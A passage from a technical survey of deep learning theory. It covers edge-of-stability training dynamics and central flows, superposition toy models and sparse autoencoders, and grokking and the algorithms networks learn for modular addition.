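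Other researchers built examples small enough to analyze rigorously. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, and proves why. Many other simple models can also be trained at high sharpness without diverging, but their final sharpness is often much further below 2/η. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) reproduces the repeated cycles and loss spikes using inputs with only two features. Fitting the small feature makes the weights grow, which raises the sharpness, while a large irrelevant feature provides the stabilizing effect.

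### Central flows

In real networks, several directions usually reach the threshold together. Their oscillations interact, often chaotically, which makes them impractical to track individually. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues instead calculated the average path of training.

With one oscillating direction, the average of x is zero, so the sideways movement drops out. The average of x², written σ², is not zero, which leaves

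dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This central flow is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness. The researchers found σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η, as it does in experiments. The penalty exactly cancels progressive sharpening only when σ² = 2α/β. The two-variable model gives the same value because its sharpness ends each cycle where it began, so the two effects must balance on average. In the example above, x² ranges from 0.01 to 14.6 but averages 2.

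When several directions oscillate, σ² is replaced by a covariance matrix, which describes how the oscillations vary together. Three conditions determine this matrix uniquely: no curvature may rise above 2/η, only directions at that threshold may oscillate, and the matrix must be a valid covariance matrix. When every curvature is below 2/η, the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary gradient flow.

The central flow also separates the loss along the average path from the loss added by the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues proved that the first part never rises. The second is about σ²/η, and it accounts for the gap between this steady decline and the higher, jagged curve that developers see. The learning rate therefore sets how fast the weights move along the path and, through the limit of 2/η, also changes the path itself.

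### How well the flows match training

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six types of network. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 images, while an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba network sorted sequences. They trained the networks with squared error and cross-entropy losses, using three optimizers: gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum), and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all the weights.

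Each optimizer and its central flow were run from the same starting weights. The distance between the two generally stayed small, while ordinary gradient flow moved steadily further from the optimizer after training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss, the size of the gradients and the network's outputs. In a vision transformer whose weights oscillated along three directions, it predicted the average size of the oscillation along each one, even though the individual movements looked erratic.

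Researchers already knew that sharpness plateaus at 2/η, so explaining the plateau is not a new prediction. Predicting the path of all the weights and the size of the oscillations is a much stricter test, especially since the flow has no parameters to fit to the training run. But the theory is not fully derived from first principles, because the condition that sharpness stays at the threshold comes from experiment. The averaging argument is also informal.

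The central flow matches real training less closely at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt nonlinear functions such as ReLU. The match is generally closer for squared error than for cross-entropy. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverges when the central flow does not. Calculating the flow also takes a lot of compute, so the experiments used only small networks and datasets. The researchers expect it to work for larger ones because the edge of stability also appears in them, but they could not test this.

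### What adaptive optimizers do

Engineers often say that RMSProp and Adam adapt their steps to the curvature, although neither optimizer computes it. Central flows explain how this can happen. Oscillation is strongest in sharp directions and makes the gradients there large. Both optimizers divide by the recent size of the gradients, so they take smaller steps in those directions.

For the simplified RMSProp, the result is exact on average. At the edge of stability, its step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable value for the current sharpness S. The learning rate that a developer chooses then affects the step size only indirectly, by changing the strength of the sharpness penalty. A higher rate can slow training at first, but it steers the weights to flatter regions, where the optimizer can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow, training became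 slower in the long run.

Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each weight. In the central flow, these step sizes often settle at the solution of an optimization problem involving the Hessian. One part of this problem makes the steps large while keeping training stable, and the other slows training down. Step sizes calculated without the second part would have lowered the loss faster at the points the researchers checked. This suggests a way to improve the optimizer, though they did not turn it into a practical method.

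### Small batches

The small batches that developers normally use change the stability condition. Suppose η = 0.1 and two batches have curvatures of 30 and 2 in the same direction. Their average curvature is 16, so each full-batch step multiplies the error by −0.6, and training is stable. But a step on the first batch multiplies the error by −2, and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.8. After both steps, the error has grown in magnitude by a factor of 1.6.

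Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. The average, which they call batch sharpness, rises to about 2/η during training with small batches, while the full-batch sharpness stays lower. They proved that training becomes unstable when batch sharpness goes clearly above this level. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) found that training with momentum also takes place at an edge of this kind, in a way that depends on the batch size. In one test that slightly changed the settings during training, destabilizing changes near the edge made the loss spike, while stabilizing ones did not.

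*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the gap between the two measures of sharpness. Self-stabilization may already explain part of the gap, because small batches keep the weights fluctuating even below the threshold, and Simon and colleagues note that random fluctuations penalize curvature as oscillations do.

Cohen and colleagues were unsure whether stochastic training follows any smooth average path. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives equations for both the average weights and the spread around them. In the full-batch case, the plateau at 2/η follows from these equations and no longer has to be assumed. The central flow is the special case in which the spread adjusts instantly. *Edge Flow* (2026), a model of full-batch training, also gives the size of the oscillation its own equation. It reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η before settling, which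 the central flow leaves out. In a test on a convolutional network, however, the weights predicted by the two flows were closer to each other than to those of real gradient descent, so the extra detail didn't remove the main error.

### Adam and Muon

The original central flows did not cover momentum, so they did not cover Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) filled this gap with a related continuous model. The model tracked Adam's steps accurately in full-batch training and predicted where the sharpness, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, levels off. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) has since set out to unify this type of model with the central flow. It is less clear how Adam's changing step sizes drive the sharpness towards the threshold, and *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that few researchers have studied this.

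Muon, the optimizer that spreads its updates over many directions, is harder to fit into the theory. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) calculated the sharpness after adjusting for Muon's step sizes. On CIFAR-10, this adjusted sharpness rose above the threshold that limits Adam and RMSProp, yet training remained stable. They left open where Muon's own stability boundary lies.

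Muon may still have an edge of stability, but under a different measure of sharpness. The ordinary threshold is based on the straight-line length of a step, while Muon in effect limits how far an update to a weight matrix can stretch any input. Islamov and colleagues reported in 2026 that gradient descent with such alternative measures of size also operates at an edge of stability. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites their result and examines the question in language models.

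### Why the sharpness rises

Self-stabilization explains what stops the sharpness from rising, but not why it rises. Theorists can prove that progressive sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues say no one has yet explained it quantitatively in realistic nonlinear networks.

In the experiments in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), sharpness rose more with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches, while the effect of width was inconsistent. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, in one small nonlinear model, sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. Training this model moves examples closer to the boundary between the two categories, where the loss is most curved. The proof requires a large learning rate and carefully chosen starting weights, so it shows one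 way sharpening can happen but does not establish the usual cause.

### Does a flatter solution work better on new data?

If large learning rates keep the sharpness low, they might also help a network do well on examples it hasn't seen. The idea that flat minima generalize better dates to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the usual reasons. Weights in a flat region need less precision, so the solution has a shorter description, and simpler solutions tend to generalize. Flatness can also mean the network separates the categories by a wider margin.

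A well-known objection, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) credits to Dinh and colleagues, is that weights that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. For example, when the network f(x) = abx is trained with loss ½(f − y)² on a single data point with x = 1 and y = 1, any weights with ab = 1 fit it perfectly and compute the same function, f(x) = x. The sharpness at such a solution is a² + b², which is 2 if both weights are 1, but about 100 if a = 10 and b = 0.1. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not at the second, even though their predictions are identical. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling of weights, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalizes.

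Sharpness could still be a useful indicator of generalization among networks trained in similar ways. Čović and colleagues found that sharper solutions tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 among networks trained with the same optimizer. Sharpness thus accounted for about 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. These correlations are substantial, but they do not show that lowering sharpness would reduce the gap.

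Other results point the opposite way. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that weight decay, training on altered copies of images, and a method designed to seek flat regions often led to sharper solutions. These solutions could generalize better and give more reliable confidence estimates. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat solutions do badly on new data while sharp ones do perfectly. These artificial examples show that flatter solutions do not always generalize better, but they do not show how often this happens in practice. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews experiments on both sides and shows that guarantees based only on flatness are uninformative unless the solutions are flat enough.

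The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that flatness protects a network when someone later changes its weights. This is close to what sharpness measures, and it is consistent with Watts and colleagues' finding that pre-training in flatter regions reduces forgetting after fine-tuning or compression. The theory of the edge of stability offers little help so far in predicting performance on new data. It treats the loss as a given surface and ignores what the network has learned, so it can predict where training will go but not whether the result will generalize.

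## Superposition and the search for features

Interpretability researchers try to identify a trained network's features, the properties of the input that it represents internally, such as whether a text is in French. This would be easy if each neuron stood for one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a toy model to show how this can happen. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

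### Two features in one dimension

The model takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a hidden layer with only m dimensions, and tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The output layer uses the transpose of W and adds a bias b. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero most of the time, and in the basic version they are independent. The loss is the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

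In the smallest case, two features share one hidden dimension. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, their weights are +1 and −1, and there is no bias.

| Features | Hidden value | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

When only the first feature is active, the second output would be −1, but the ReLU replaces it with zero. When both are active, they cancel and the network loses both. If each feature is independently active with probability p, both are active with probability p², so sharing the dimension gives an average error of 2p². Dedicating the dimension to the first feature loses the second whenever it is active, which gives an average error of p. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.01, its average error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for dedicating the dimension.

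This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, sharing a dimension would give a loss of 2p, always twice the loss from dedicating the dimension to one feature. This is why a linear network stores no more features than it has dimensions.

Whether sharing is better also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, dedicating the dimension to the first gives a loss of 0.1p and sharing gives 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below about 0.09. As p falls below that value, the better choice for the second weight jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps when they trained the model on features with values between 0 and 1, and compared them to phase changes in physics.

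In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly and found that one of the transitions is smooth rather than a jump. McGrath also found a third solution, in which both weights are about 0.71 and each output is the average of the two inputs. With features of 0 or 1, its loss is p(1 − p), which is lower than the loss for opposite weights when p is above one-third.

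### Regular shapes

With more features, the trained networks arranged them in regular shapes. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

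Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is feature i's vector, Ŵ_i is that vector scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all features, including i. Three unit vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle have inner products of −½ with each other, so each has D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. In the trained networks, the values of D clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

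| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how charged particles on a sphere settle when they repel each other. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, so only feature directions that point partly the same way cause errors. Training therefore pushes the directions apart.

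Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of these results. The Redwood group also found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

If superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, one remedy is to train networks without it. In the toy model, penalizing the hidden activations prevents superposition but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected this increase to be large in language models, which store many rare features. Another option is to train the network as usual and then look for the overlapping directions.

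A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by reversing the toy model. The toy model compresses a long list of known features into a short vector, whereas an SAE expands a short vector h of activations from a real network into a long list f of unknown features:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction of h, and the second penalizes active entries, so most entries of f are zero for any input. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature direction. Researchers read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common. They can also change the network's activations along the corresponding direction and see how its output changes.

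The approach relies on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how wide a representation this requires. Recovering any combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of features active at once. Searching for the sparsest explanation of each input requires a width only roughly proportional to the number of active features. An SAE's encoder is faster but weaker than such a search because it is one linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function.

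*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) was among the first papers to apply SAEs to language models. Others soon scaled up the method to extract millions of candidate features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) presents this path from hypothesis to toy model to working tool as an example for other interpretability research.

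### The record of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have used SAEs to find many directions they can describe, including ones for particular words, places and people. In its discussion, *Quick paper review* says that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of SAEs in production. It doesn't name the company or the use, so this is evidence that someone finds SAEs worth running, but not of how well they work.

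SAEs have fared less well in tests against simpler methods. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a network's activations. The team had once listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals, but it then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. This was part of a wider turn to pragmatic interpretability, which a later section covers.

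This comparison is not entirely fair to SAEs, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already chosen, while an SAE needs no labels and might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. A contributor to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* accepts that similar negative results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovery, but still finds them disappointing, having hoped SAEs would be more broadly useful.

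It is hard to tell a real feature from one that merely looks meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights. The usual automated scores, which measure how well a verbal description predicts when an entry is active, did not separate these networks from trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect patterns in the text it receives. A high score may therefore show only that an SAE has found a pattern in the text, not a feature that the network learned to use.

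Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They restricted some SAEs so that their directions could barely move from random starting values, and these still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. On artificial data with known features, three of the four types of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

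The size of the SAE also affects which features it finds. Greenspan and colleagues describe how a "scientist" feature in a small SAE can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. The larger SAE may be capturing finer detail, but the splitting makes it hard to say how many features the network has.

The original toy model is still useful for testing newer methods because its true features are known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used it to test a method that splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. The correct answer for the toy model has one part for each column of W, whereas no correct answer is known yet for a language model.

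### Superposition as an explanation of scaling laws

Superposition may also explain why wider language models have a lower loss. The regression models in an earlier section derive this from a power law in the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that superposition can produce a power law without one. (The second Liu is Ziming Liu, whose essays the first section discusses.)

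The toy model was trained on features that occur with different frequencies, and weight decay controlled how much superposition developed. With weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, about as many as it has hidden dimensions, and ignores the rest. As in the regression models, the loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from their overlaps. In a network of width m, the m squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two unrelated directions is therefore about 1/m, and doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this relationship across a wide range of feature frequency patterns, except when a few features were much more common than the rest, which made the loss fall faster.

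They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final layer, which converts the network's internal vector into a prediction of the next token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The researchers also fitted the models' losses with the formula

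L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they converted the published exponent for the number of weights, 0.35, into one for width. The number of weights grows as m^2.52, which gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both figures are slightly below the predicted value of 1. The match is impressive because the theory has no adjustable exponent, but it doesn't establish that superposition is the cause. Even random vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps alone don't show that training arranged the directions in any special way. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They acknowledge that other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m in some cases, such as when many parts of a network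 do the same task with independent errors.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, showed that the 1/m law holds only above a critical width. They trained the toy model with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped others, even though all the features were statistically identical. Past the critical width, the networks stored every feature and the loss began to fall as 1/m. The critical width grows roughly as

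E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features and n is the total number. Below it, the loss depends only weakly on width. Applying this to a language model would require knowing how many features are active at once, which SAEs can't yet establish reliably.

Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could make small models perform as well as larger ones. If so, the original hope of training networks without superposition would conflict with making them efficient.

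### When features are correlated

The basic toy model assumes independent features, but real features often occur together. In the two-feature example, suppose both features are always active together. Opposite weights now lose both every time. But if both weights are 0.71, each output is the average of the two inputs and equals 1, as it should. Half of each output comes from the other feature, so the interference helps.

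Elhage and colleagues had already trained small networks on correlated features. The networks put these features at right angles when there was room, side by side when there was not, and merged them when there was very little room. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens with the correlations in real text. Their features were 10,000 common words, and each example recorded which of these words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia.

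The trained networks grouped words with related meanings and placed the months in a circle, in calendar order, instead of forming regular shapes like those in the original toy model. "December" pointed in a similar direction to "Christmas", so when both words were in a passage, "December" helped the network restore "Christmas". Researchers had already found such groups and circles in real language models.

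The effect was strongest for words too rare to have a nearly dedicated direction. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but it did better in 81% of the real passages that contained the word, because related words helped. The ReLU still mattered because it stopped the network from outputting "Beatles" whenever those related words appeared without it.

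The groups were clear with 200 hidden dimensions and fainter with 800, but adding weight decay made them clear again. Keeping features apart and filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so for 10,000 words the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. In a solution that relies entirely on correlations, they need only add up to the number of dimensions, so weight decay favours that solution.

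This resembles the word2vec solution described in the earlier section on deep linear networks, where the strongest modes capture the broadest patterns in the text. It also limits what we can learn about geometry from the original toy model, because that model's shapes depend on its features being independent. However, circles can appear without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks to add numbers on a clock face, using data in which every pair of numbers occurred equally often. Circles still appeared because the networks used sines and cosines to calculate the answer.

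### Computing with too few neurons

So far the toy model only stores features and reads them back. A real network also has to calculate with them, and Elhage and colleagues argued that it can do this in superposition too. They trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the neurons handled more than 20, with some errors.

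A later example seemed clearer but turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Compressed Computation, a toy model in which 50 neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A model that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.083 per feature, after adjusting for how often the inputs are active. The trained model had a lower loss, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

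Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason for the low loss. The model places its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and has a connection that carries them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlap slightly, a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this leak as well as by computing ReLUs. Their task is therefore equivalent to learning

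y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the correction.

The advantage on sparse inputs disappeared when the researchers set M to zero and grew, up to a point, when they made M larger. When they took a model trained with M and continued training it without M, the loss quickly returned to that of computing only half the functions. The neurons mostly worked along the 50 strongest directions of M. Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain the trained weights, which is why their title includes "probably", but their experiments undermine most of the original evidence.

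In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed the task so that it did produce the intended behaviour. Heimersheim had also worked on the critique. They removed the leaking connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Errors of 1 and 0 on two features have squares that add up to 1, while errors of 0.8 on both have squares that add up to 1.28, so squared error favours neglecting one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours treating both equally.

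With squared error, the network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of what it would have been if it had computed only half. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. To check that these combinations explained the network's behavior, the researchers took the activations produced by one feature and moved them to the neurons of another feature whose combination was the same size. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature every time. A simplified network with these combinations and just three adjustable numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

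This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. However, developers don't train language models on the fourth power of the error, so the result doesn't show that language models compute this way. Shi and colleagues also cite proofs that, for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them.

### What has been confirmed in large models

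The most secure part of the theory is that language models represent more things than they have dimensions. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the vectors that represent them have at most a few thousand entries. Researchers can measure how much these vectors overlap because they know what the tokens are. Features more abstract than tokens probably also outnumber the dimensions, but nobody has a complete list of them to check.

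Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the toy model has more of them when features are sparser, and that in the image network Inception they are more common in later layers, where features are probably rarer. But researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons before the toy model existed, so the model explains them after the fact rather than predicting them. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition if a network stores its features at right angles to each other but not in line with the neurons.

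Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less certain that its geometry and the sudden changes during training would. Their caution about the geometry was justified, since the arrangements found in language models look more like those of Prieto and colleagues than like regular shapes. Computation in superposition has only indirect support in large models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which disturbing a language model's activations gave signs of feature-specific error correction, which some theories of computation in superposition require.

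Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend most on the assumption that a network's activations are sums of a fixed set of sparse features, each with its own direction. The toy model can't test this assumption because its designers built it in. An SAE can't easily test it either, because it produces a sparse list of features whether or not the network has them. Stronger evidence would come from correctly predicting how changing a proposed feature inside a language model affects the model's behaviour, especially on inputs unlike those used to find the feature.

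## Modular addition and sudden generalisation

Modular addition is a small enough task that researchers can work out exactly which features a trained network uses, which nobody can yet do for a language model. Sums wrap around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Formally, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. A network trains on some entries of the p × p table of answers and has to predict the rest.

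### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to complete tables of this kind. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show which numbers were larger or next to each other. In the best-known run, a network was trained on half of the table for division mod 97. It fitted these examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but barely generalised to the other half until about step 100,000. By nearly a million steps, it got almost all of the other half right.

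More data shortened the delay. On a table of ways to combine permutations of five objects, the networks needed at least about a quarter of the entries to generalise. Near that limit, removing one percentage point of the data made generalisation take 40% to 50% longer. With much more data, accuracy on the training and test examples rose together. On some tables, the networks did not generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y mod 97, they only memorised the examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

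### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to find out what happens during the delay. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 sums mod 113, and it generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The network had learned the following algorithm.

1. Turn each number into an angle. The first layer represents a by cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which give a position on a circle. It does this for several whole numbers k, called frequencies.
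2. Add the angles. The middle layers multiply these values together and use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, along with the matching one for sines.
3. Score every possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies.

Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. The table shows the scores for 3 + 4 mod 5, where the right answer is 2.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
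|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score from k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding a second widens the gap between its score and those of the wrong answers. This matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

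Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the waves found in its weights by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions that the output layer reads (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

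They then used the five frequencies to look back over the training run with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only these frequencies in the output to show how well the algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss removes them to show how well the network does on its training examples without the algorithm.

| Epochs | What the measures showed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell together | The network memorized its examples |
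| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat | The algorithm gradually took over from memorization |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly dropped and the weights shrank sharply | Weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers |

The algorithm therefore formed gradually, and the jump came only when memorized answers stopped interfering with it. This account of one network is convincing but retrospective, because the measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

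### One algorithm or several?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the transformer led to what looked like a different algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the Clock. When they fixed the network's attention to weight both inputs equally, the network instead averaged the two positions on the circle. They called this method the Pizza because it divides the inside of the circle into slices that each correspond to an answer.

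The direction of the midpoint reveals the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The score from each frequency is therefore

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor causes problems when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In a network trained on addition mod 59, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and compared the scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got only 32.8% of the sums right with one circle but 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

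McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers.

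A prime such as 59 has no such factors, but a neuron that follows a wave still responds to the group of numbers near the wave's peaks. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and the right answer is the number that those groups share. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and ordinary networks with up to four layers.

Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer will beat every wrong one by a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that

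m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance of a 10% lead, four frequencies are enough when p = 113, and 12 are enough when p is a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly as the logarithm of p. The common account is a persuasive description of how computation is distributed across the neurons. But the Clock and the Pizza are not identical, since they still make errors on different pairs of numbers when the researchers isolate a circle.

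### Why networks learn waves

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. The network has two layers, and its neurons square their inputs. A neuron of frequency k receives

cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, which shift the waves sideways. Squaring this sum produces several waves, including one that depends on a + b. The output weights follow a wave with phase φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, which makes the a + b waves from all the neurons add up. The phases are otherwise random, so the unwanted waves nearly cancel if there are enough neurons. Trained networks had phases that approximately obeyed the same rule.

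In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mechanism by training a ReLU network on addition mod 23, then swapping the ReLU for other functions without retraining. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value, x² or x⁴, but accuracy fell to about 4%, or chance, with x or x³. The theory explains this difference because ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions from x cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases, leaving only the symmetric part |x| to contribute to the answer.

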